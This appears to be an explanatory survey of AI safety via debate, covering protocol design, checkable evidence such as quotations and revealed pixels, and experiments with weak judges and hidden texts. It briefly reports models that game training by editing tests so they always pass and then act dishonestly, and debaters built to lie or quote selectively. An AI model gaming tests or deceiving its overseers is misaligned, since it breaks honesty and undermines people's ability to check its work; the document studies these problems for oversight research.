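# Debate with evidence, debate with red teaming, and the range of possible debate protocols

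## The basic debate game and the choices that define a protocol

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for a person to check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. The judge decides who won, and the winner earns a reward. A developer can use the verdicts to train the debaters or to check an answer a model has already given. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

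The word "debate" also names a different technique, in which several models discuss a question among themselves and then vote, with no judge and no winner. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish it from Irving and colleagues' method, which they call judge-mediated debate. Judge-mediated debate needs a protocol, which is a full set of rules for who speaks and in what order, what the debaters may show, how the judge decides and who gets the reward.

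### Why capable systems are hard to oversee

Developers train most language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. This depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues ordered tasks by how well people can do this. For some tasks, a person can simply show the system what to do. For others, the person can't do the task but can easily recognise success, as when a robot does a backflip. In the hardest cases, the person can neither do the task nor reliably recognise a good result, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken and need criticising in turn, and so on, and debate makes this series of criticisms into a game for two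 players.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences and hands over a paper and its code. The agent has made many decisions between plausible options. It may also have broken unwritten rules, for instance by computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and writing up the most surprising one. Someone who read only the finished paper might never find out. Li and colleagues point out that even an expert would struggle to judge the whole output directly.

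Mistaken approval also affects a model's later answers, because training reinforces whatever earned it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model merely to sound truthful. Li and colleagues describe software-engineering training in which slight errors in the set-up let models "solve" tasks by editing the tests so that they always pass. Some of those models later behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. Christiano argued more broadly, in lectures published in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. As outputs get longer and more complex, the human who judges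 them is "fast becoming the weak link", according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026).

Debate is one of several proposed approaches to the problem of scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames this problem as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it is assessing. Debate remains mostly a research proposal, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The closest example Li and colleagues mention is a large training run for mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticised proofs and another criticised those criticisms.

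### The game of 2018

The simplest version has five steps. Irving and colleagues illustrated it with a question about holidays and two debaters named Alice and Bob.

1. Both debaters see the question: "Where should I go on vacation?"
2. Each debater states an answer. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. (They are free to give the same answer.)
3. The debaters take turns making short statements. Alice objects that Bali is out, since the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.
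4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as: the winner is the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. Each debater therefore tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge's opinion changes with each new fact. Bali looks better at first because it is warmer, then the passport problem makes Alaska look better, and then the expedited service makes Bali look better again. The debate therefore continues until a debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind, or until it reaches its length limit. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, since a judge might have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

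All of this happens during training. Afterwards, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, describes the same approach, in which the systems could learn to be honest through reinforcement learning if the rules favour honesty. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce, so they suggested training another model to predict the human's verdicts and judge most of the debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so this model would not have to be as capable as the debaters.

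The scheme's usefulness depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper, which is that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies should expect the opponent to expose the lie and win. Irving and colleagues also hoped that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone), both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training methods would come close to such an equilibrium and stay there. Finally, they hoped that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures, so that developers would have no reason to avoid the method.

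Irving and colleagues treated the central claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting, and they did not claim to have proved any of this for human judges. They also described ways training might go wrong even if the claim holds. For example, both debaters might become honest and, with no lies left to catch, lose the skill of catching them. One debater could then return to lying and win for a while. The claim also assumes opponents of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Running two copies of the same model resolves this last problem.

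### How one line of argument can stand for all of them

A full justification for choosing Alaska or Bali would cover beaches, temperatures, the time of year, Hawaii as an alternative, and every reply to each of these points. We can picture it as a tree in which each statement branches into all its possible replies. The tree would be too large for any judge to read, but a debate shows the judge only one path through it.

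Irving and colleagues explained why one path can be enough by comparing debate with the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on every possible continuation, and a beginner can't work that out. But a beginner can watch two very strong players finish one game from that position and count the score. Each player chose the best moves it could find, so the result is evidence about the moves nobody played. This inference depends on the players' skill, so if Bob overlooks the winning reply, the path the judge sees gives a wrong impression of the tree.

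Debate needs some unusual rules for this to work. A debater who changes argument midway has conceded. If Alice responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should win, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debater also wins by refuting just one of the opponent's points, however many there were, whereas competitive debating between humans penalises speakers who leave points unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, a judge may still believe the moving one after Alice has exposed the misleading one.

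The same paper gives a mathematical analogy in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the complexity class P, and by checking a single proposed solution it can answer those in NP. With two optimal debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

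Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large claim by checking a small one. There are six primes between 1 and 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Under the rules, Alice must split the claim into two halves, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the claim about 13 to 16. Alice then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and Bob challenges the claim about 15–16. Alice has to say which of those two numbers is prime and picks 15. The judge checks only that number, finds that it is 3 times 5, and awards the win to Bob.

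The judge checked that the halves added up to the whole and tested one number at the end, without counting anything itself. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute over the first billion numbers takes about thirty rounds. If Alice had told the truth, both halves would have been correct at every stage, and Bob would have gained nothing by challenging them. Irving and colleagues noted that the same halving settles a dispute about a long simulation if none of its steps are random. Alice states the situation at the midpoint, and Bob picks the half that contains the mistake.

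This result may not carry over to real debates, and its inventors called it only an analogy. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. When the debaters' computing power is limited, one of them can make an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can feasibly find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also objects that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts about the world that it has learned and they have not, so a theory of oversight should start from learning. The passport example fits this objection rather well, because the judge lacked a fact about passport offices that no amount of computation would have supplied.

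### Irving's two additions, and the other choices

In July 2022, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Irving, by then at DeepMind, what had become of debate. Irving said he was still pursuing it in a broader form. One could do "debate plus evidence or debate plus more aggressive red teaming", and there was "a large space of protocols". (Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs, arguments or strategies that make a system fail.) He did not define either addition, but the rest of the interview gives some idea of what he had in mind. It discusses at length a model that supports its answers with quotations and a method for using one language model to find questions that make another misbehave. Irving now took debate in its most general sense to be models critiquing themselves. He was fairly confident that future systems would do this, and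 less confident about the rest.

The table lists the main decisions a designer has to make. Some options in the same row can be used together, and a protocol can combine choices from different rows fairly freely.

| Choice | Options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | The experimenter assigns opposite answers; one or both debaters choose; a critic may agree with the answer | Whether debaters have to argue for answers they think false |
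| Turns | Alternating; simultaneous; two debates per question with the order swapped | Whether speaking first or last brings an advantage |
| Evidence | None; pixels; quotations that software has matched against their source; test results | What the judge can accept without trusting a debater |
| Attack | Any single statement; the way the opponent has divided up a claim; only the proposed answer | Which mistakes an opponent can expose |
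| Judge's part | Silent until the verdict; asks questions or gives a provisional opinion | Whether a misunderstanding comes to light in time |
| Breakdown of claims | Free text; division into smaller claims, one of which goes on to the next round | How narrow the dispute is when the judge decides it |
| Scoring | Win or loss; a graded score; the probability that the judge gives to each answer | How much a losing debater can gain by gambling |

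**Sides.** Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to choose what to argue. They thought this was important because rewarding a debater for defending an answer the experimenter knows to be false would amount to training it to deceive. Experimenters usually assign sides anyway. One reason is that human debaters may tell the truth out of habit, which would leave nothing to test. Another is that if the honest side can beat any liar, a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied a compromise called open debate, in which one language model argues for the answer it prefers and its opponent must argue for the other. Elasky and colleagues loosened the rules further by having a proposer write an answer and letting a critic decide whether to agree with it, so both can be right and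 both can win. If the participants stop competing altogether, as in the truth-seeking discussions of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the procedure is no longer a debate as Irving and colleagues defined it in 2018.

A debater might also argue that nobody can tell. Alice, for example, could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank with confidence. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward such an answer, but only when the debater successfully defends it against an opponent who tries to show that the question has a clear answer. Otherwise debaters could safely plead ignorance on every question. Similarly, for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

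**Turns.** When debaters alternate, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's last statement, and the first cannot reply. Simultaneous statements remove this asymmetry but may make the game harder to learn. Playing both orders also removes it but gives the judge twice as much to read. Another remedy is to give the disadvantaged side extra points, as Go does by giving the second player 6.5, but this isn't possible when the judge only names a winner. The choice may matter little in practice. Kenton and colleagues compared alternating with simultaneous turns and found no significant difference in how often judges were right. However, their debaters were models that were instructed but not trained to debate, and trained debaters might learn to exploit the last word. In their experiment with human debaters, Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements followed by alternating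 turns. They also held back each pair of speeches until both were ready, because liars tended to take longer to write theirs and the judge might have noticed.

**Who is playing.** Two variants in the 2018 paper change the debaters. In one, each debater can read the other's activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) from earlier steps. Alice could then easily discover that Bob was lying on purpose, but she would still have to convince the judge. The other variant uses a new pair of agents at every step, and the judge decides who won each exchange. An agent that enters at step seven has no motive to defend a lie from step two. But the judge must assess single statements from the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than assessing the whole, just as a beginner can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. Adding agents also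 turns debate into a game with many players, which is harder to solve than a game with two.

**Scoring.** If only winning counts, a debater who is behind has an incentive to take risks. This may encourage a search for subtle arguments that could prove important, or it may encourage lying. As a remedy, Irving and colleagues proposed graded scores, where the judge gives Alice a number *a* between −1 and 1 and Bob receives −*a*. A debater who is behind then has a reason to avoid gambles that worsen their expected score.

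Michael and colleagues used a different graded rule. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Suppose the judge currently gives a debater's answer a probability of 20 per cent, and a reckless claim would raise it to 58 per cent one time in three and otherwise lower it to 1 per cent. Under a rule that gives the win to the likelier answer, the claim gives the debater a one-in-three chance of winning instead of a certain loss. Under the logarithmic rule, it lowers the expected score from about −2.3 to about −4.7, even though the average probability stays the same. The logarithmic rule requires the judge to state sensible probabilities, which the original game does not.

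### What experimenters compare debate with

Debate experiments are meant to show how debate would work when the debaters are far more capable than the judge, but Irving and colleagues had no such systems in 2018. They instead used debaters who knew more than the judge. In this set-up, called information asymmetry, the debaters see something that the judge cannot, and the protocol limits how much of it they can pass on. The hidden object was a picture in their small experiment, and in most later work it is a text. Kenton and colleagues consider information asymmetry an incomplete substitute for a gap in capability, because superhuman systems will presumably also be better at mathematics, logic and other kinds of reasoning. They therefore added tasks in which a weaker model judges stronger ones and all of them see the same material.

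An experimenter also needs a baseline. The obvious one is to let the judge answer without help, and a protocol that cannot improve on this is of little use. Testing whether a second debater is worth having requires another baseline. Michael and colleagues used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one answer with no opponent. The experimenter assigns that answer at random, so the consultant defends the correct one half the time. Michael and colleagues allowed the consultant's arguments to be twice as long as a single debater's, to keep the amount of argument per round the same.

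They intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person with less knowledge has to evaluate an expert who may be unreliable, and consultancy makes this explicit by ordering half of the consultants to mislead. Because the assignment is random, the answer a consultant argues for is no evidence of which answer is correct, and a judge who always agrees will be right half of the time. The design is still in use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes a consultancy condition to simulate the RLHF signal.

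However, consultancy may be too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues raised this concern about their own results, since a consultant that argues for a falsehood half of the time is little help to a judge. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chose, as a model in ordinary use would. Elasky and colleagues prefer this as the cleaner comparison because the judge still hears no critic, but the consultant doesn't have to defend an answer it would never have given.

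Judge accuracy in open consultancy can be misleading. In the tests of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose the correct answer on 84 per cent of the questions where judge and consultant had the same text-only material. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would have scored 84 per cent on those questions while accepting every one of its errors. Kenton and colleagues therefore reported judge accuracy separately for when the consultant was right and when it was wrong, and compared open consultancy with open debate, where a model also picks its own side.

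A debate also gives the judge two speakers instead of the one in consultancy, so any benefit might come from hearing a second opinion rather than from the argument between them. Double consultancy checks for this. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two experts each write a case over five turns without seeing the other's, and the judge reads both in random order.

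## How checkable evidence enters a debate

A debate narrows a large dispute to a small one, which helps only if the judge can settle the small one. Irving calls the end points of an argument its leaves. In the dispute about prime numbers, the leaf was the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge tested it by division. The holiday debate, however, ended with Bob's statement that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice denies this, a judge who knows nothing about passport offices can't tell which of them is right, and more argument won't help.

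Irving told Filan that leaves could be facts that every human knows, but that there aren't many of those. Evidence provides more leaves. It is material that the debater did not write and cannot alter, such as a pixel, a quotation or a test result. In the holiday debate, Bob could show the judge the line on the passport office's website that gives the processing time, and software could confirm that the line appears there. The judge then only has to read it and decide whether it supports Bob's figure.

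Irving and colleagues' 2018 design let debaters show the judge selected parts of the evidence because some questions come with more material than a person could look at. In one of their examples, the question is whether a 10-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports a theory about the early universe. The debaters examine the whole photograph and show the judge a small region. Similarly, if the answer is a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the judge reads only the passages that the debaters pick out.

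Revealing evidence works only if the evidence "cannot be a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Alice says heads, Bob says tails, and a liar can say anything as easily as an honest debater can. Revealing the coin settles the question. Most evidence falls between these two cases, because the judge sees only part of something genuine, and a debater chose that part.

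### The pixel games

Irving and colleagues tested this situation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The honest debater argued for the right digit and the liar for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, for a total of four in one version of the game and six in the other. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that happened to fit the wrong digit.

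The judge was a small neural network. Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained it on images that showed only four or six randomly chosen pixels, giving it the position and brightness of each. With random pixels and no debate, it named the right digit 48.2 per cent of the time from four pixels and 59.4 per cent from six. They then kept the judge fixed, because training it together with the debaters would have made a poor test. Someone would have needed to know the right answers during the debates, and debate is meant for cases where nobody does.

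A search program played both debaters. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and looked up how the judge would respond to them. The experiment therefore approximates debaters who play almost perfectly and can predict the judge exactly. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one lie |
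|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, most of the improvement came from making the liar commit to a claim first. Suppose the digit is a 5. Without a commitment, the liar can reveal pixels that suggest an 8, then switch to a 6 once the honest debater's pixels have made the 8 unlikely, because any wrong guess by the judge counts as a win for the liar. A liar who has committed to 8 must keep defending it, and the judge only compares 8 with 5. Irving and colleagues did not want the liar to lose through an unlucky choice of lie, so they played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and kept the liar's best result. They saw the effect of commitment as a small-scale example of why short debates can work at all, since declaring a claim in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has to cover.

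Commitment also reduced the advantage of playing second. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5 per cent of games when playing second but only 67.4 per cent when playing first. With commitment, it won 90.4 per cent when playing second and 87.4 per cent when playing first.

The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels in the pen stroke. An honest debater defending a 5 could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow it. Debaters therefore couldn't prove that something was missing, and quotations from documents have much the same limitation.

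In the second game, two people debate in ordinary language whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can see the photograph, but the judge can't. They can say anything and draw rectangles to point to parts of the image, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole game. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says that the animal is a dog lying in grass and that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the surroundings. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice wins by revealing it.

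Alice rarely needs to use her pixel before that. If she states a pixel's colour and Bob knows that she is lying, he can reveal the pixel and win immediately. If he doesn't, the judge can take her statement as true. The threat of revealing one pixel can therefore support a long series of spoken claims. Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and found in informal play that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play. They left formal experiments for later and proposed a similar game with a Wikipedia page and a budget of one word.

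### GopherCite

Pixels are convenient because the rules of the game guarantee that they are genuine. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system for supplying this kind of guarantee for text. Irving, a co-author, had previously worked on summarising articles, on the assumption that the article would contain everything a judge needed. That was wrong, because good summaries also explained jargon or converted currencies. GopherCite was meant to let people ask about anything and to look up what was needed.

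GopherCite used a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind and worked as follows.

1. The system sent the user's question to Google Search and collected the top results.
2. The model read the pages one at a time and wrote up to 64 candidate answers. Each consisted of a short claim, the title of a page and a quotation from it. While the model was quoting, software allowed it to produce only words that continued an exact passage of the page.
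3. People rated pairs of such answers during training. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the answer they preferred.
4. A smaller model, the reward model, learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict these preferences. It scored the candidates, and the system returned the best one. Menick and colleagues also used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.
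5. If the best score was too low, the system could reply "I don't know".

On 115 short factual questions, raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported 80 per cent of the time, compared with 83.5 per cent for reference answers with evidence selected by people. On 121 questions that asked for an explanation, the system scored 67 per cent. When it declined to answer the 30 per cent of questions where its confidence was lowest, its scores on the rest rose to about 90 per cent for the factual questions and 80 per cent for the explanations. The raters seem to have read the quotations, because they accepted only 3.5 per cent of correct answers when Menick and colleagues paired them with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia page.

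However, an answer can be plausible, supported and false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a test set written to draw false answers from language models. Raters found 59.3 per cent of the TruthfulQA answers from one version of GopherCite plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative.

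Menick and colleagues thought that clearer instructions to raters would help somewhat, but they also saw a problem with the format itself. Hardly anyone has published a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. It did better when asked how much of their brain people use, because there are articles debunking the 10 per cent myth. Irving told Filan that he thought supported but false answers were quite infrequent on ordinary questions, but that he had no good estimate.

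Filan worried more generally that training might teach the model to find convincing evidence for whatever it has already said, since it writes its answer before looking for a quotation. Irving replied that the model has at least read the page before it answers, and that finding out why it really gave an answer is a job for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. He also said that one quotation was never meant to be enough. The project was meant to isolate the skill of quoting once, and they planned to move on to several quotations and to opponents who reply with their own.

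### From one quotation to opposing quotations

GopherCite's raters saw the quotation and the page's title, but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues also gave the reward model only the quotation, so that it would have the same information as the raters it imitated. If the next paragraph contradicted the quoted one, neither could detect it. Menick and colleagues gave the example of an answer citing a study without mentioning that several other studies failed to replicate it. They suggested that an opponent, as in debate, could search for quotations against the claim.

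In an invented example, Alice and Bob are debating whether a bridge is safe for 40-tonne lorries. Both have read an engineer's report that the judge has not seen. Alice quotes one sentence: "In June the bridge met every requirement for 40-tonne lorries." Software finds the sentence in the report and marks it as genuine. If the debate stopped here, the judge would side with Alice. But Bob quotes the next sentence: "The August flood then damaged the eastern pier, and we now advise a limit of 7.5 tonnes." Both quotations are accurate, and together they show that Bob is right.

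Alice's quotation was selective. Evidence about the bridge could also mislead the judge in other ways, and the remedies differ.

| Fault | Example | Word-for-word checking | An opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Alice invents a sentence, or changes 7.5 tonnes to 75 | Stops it | Can also expose it by showing the real text |
| Selective quotation | Alice leaves out the sentence about the flood | Lets it through | Can expose it by quoting the missing sentence |
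| Unreliable source | The engineer never looked at the eastern pier | Lets it through | Can expose it only with other evidence that the judge trusts more |
| Missing source | Nobody has inspected the bridge since the flood, or the inspection is unpublished | Has nothing to check | Can point out the gap but cannot fill it |

Neither remedy works when the only available source is wrong, or when the debaters have no source for the decisive fact. Menick and colleagues considered restricting the system to a list of trusted sources, but rejected this as a complete solution because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every question people might ask. They thought debate might instead help a person judge how reliable a source is.

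In a later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters received a set of reference sources and had to give the web address of each one they used. They were told to look for sources that countered their opponent's claims as well as sources that supported their own, and warned that they would lose credit for misrepresenting evidence.

### How often models' evidence misleads now

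Fabricated quotations have become rare in the best models. In 2022, the largest GopherCite model quoted its sources exactly about 75 per cent of the time when software did not force exact quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 medical questions from official guidelines and to attach an exact quotation to every claim. With only this instruction, eleven of the models did so for more than 90 per cent of their claims. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the source, allowing for small differences in formatting. Some smaller models were much less reliable, and only 69 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched.

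Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* They gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume, asked for a quotation from each, and used a script to search for the quotations in the articles. All 100 quotations from OpenAI's Codex and all 101 from Anthropic's Claude Code were exact. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. In a separate essay, NotebookLM also attributed to an article a sentence that came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. A checker that searched the whole web might have found this sentence and accepted it, so a checker has to compare a quotation with the source the debater names.

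An exact quotation often fails to support the whole claim. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of them. Among the eleven models that quoted reliably, this share ranged from 33 to 78 per cent. Usually the claim added a detail that was missing from the quotation. For example, one claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation supported only the use of aspirin and did not mention the week. A language model made these assessments, and two human annotators agreed with it closely on a sample.

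This fault is probably less serious in a debate than in an ordinary answer. The judge sees both the claim and the quotation, so an opponent can point out the unsupported detail without finding new evidence. The guidelines also usually contained the missing support. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. A debater challenged about the twelfth week could often answer with a second quotation, which a system limited to one quotation per answer cannot do.

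Forcing a model to quote exactly may have a drawback, however. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compared several ways of attaching quotations to answers. Restricting the model to exact passages while it wrote, or adding the passages afterwards, made it better at identifying evidence, but the selected passages matched the meaning of the claims less closely.

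Citations are less reliable when models search the open web and cite whole pages. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested research reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a relevant page, but only 39 to 77 per cent of the cited claims passed a check against the page. The check was strict, because the model doing it failed any claim that the page did not address or left unclear. On another benchmark, described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent, so results depend a good deal on the test.

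When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspected that the models were mixing up facts from too many pages. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that letting debaters search more will improve the evidence.

Al Kalbani and colleagues' tools also mistook passing mentions for substantial discussions. They correctly classified all 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in depth, but misclassified between 40 and 79 per cent of the 84 passing mentions. A debater could likewise quote a passing remark as though it were an article's main finding, either by mistake or deliberately. The quotation would pass a word-for-word check, so the opponent would have to show what the article was about.

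The same study contains an example of unreliable sources. The original article on the Spanish plume describes a layer of warm, dry air above a moist one. Several later articles call the plume warm and moist, and one of the tools repeated the error in its essay. A debater could accurately quote several articles in support of the mistaken description, and an opponent would need to know the original article to correct it.

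Some unreliable sources are planted deliberately. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. This is better than many people had feared, but the chatbots were trying to answer correctly. A debater that has to defend the false story would have a reason to find and quote the planted articles.

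The evidence on missing sources is less encouraging. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find the articles that mention the Spanish plume and compared the results with a list of 102. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. One tool reported 19 more but didn't name them. The tools missed many articles because they couldn't access them. Once the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Some older articles exist online only as scanned images, so a text search can't find anything in them.

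### What evidence assumes about sources, debaters and judges

Evidence can settle a dispute only if the source is outside the debaters' control. A debater that could publish a web page and then quote it would pass any word-for-word check. The source must also state the fact briefly enough to quote. Menick and colleagues gave the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting this claim directly would mean listing every president's occupations. In a debate, Alice can instead make the claim and challenge Bob to name a counterexample. If he can't, the judge accepts it, much as the judge in the cat-or-dog game accepts a colour that nobody disputes.

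This makes Bob's silence a kind of evidence, and its value depends on how well he can search. If Bob has no access to the library that holds the counterexample, his silence is very weak evidence. Two copies of the same model are equally skilled debaters, but they will probably miss many of the same documents. Menick and colleagues did not think silence could support statistical claims, such as the claim that fewer than 30 per cent of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". Such claims need stronger rules, as do questions about what most papers on a topic have found.

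A debater also needs a chance to reply to opposing evidence, because liars can present it too. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem with simulations that include random events. Alice could choose those events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob could respond with an equally plausible run that ends differently, but he could do the same if Alice had shown a typical run. Similarly, if Alice quotes the bridge report fairly, Bob may answer with a sentence taken out of context, and Alice then needs another turn to supply the context. A protocol with only one round of quotations would favour whoever quotes last.

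A judge can usually read a single quotation easily, but many questions depend on several pieces of evidence that support different answers. Irving and colleagues proposed that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, so that the debate still ends with a single item. This works perfectly when combining the items is as simple as adding them. They were not sure it would work in general, and a judge who doesn't understand probability may not be able to tell whether the summary gives each item the right weight.

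A debate can show a judge the right passage without helping the judge reason. Elasky and colleagues point out that in experiments with hidden stories, debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the story too. They take this as a sign that some of the gains come from finding evidence rather than from checking claims better.

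## Experiments with a text that only the debaters can read

Much of the experimental support for debate comes from one kind of test, in which the debaters have read a story and the judge has not. The stories come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most debate experiments use its science-fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long and date mainly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few judges will have read them. Experimenters usually pick hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but right when they had unlimited time. Each question has four answers, and the experimenters keep only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

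One question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. A skilled writer can quote that line and argue that only bounty hunters would demand undamaged passengers.

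### Two experiments in which debate did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers to questions about a story. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story during that time. The three conditions were the story alone, the story with both sides' passages, and the story with both the passages and the arguments.

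Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments did not help. Workers who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the passages were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no difference. A quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues thought the format might be at fault, since neither writer could reply to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, each with its own passages. They chose the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain.

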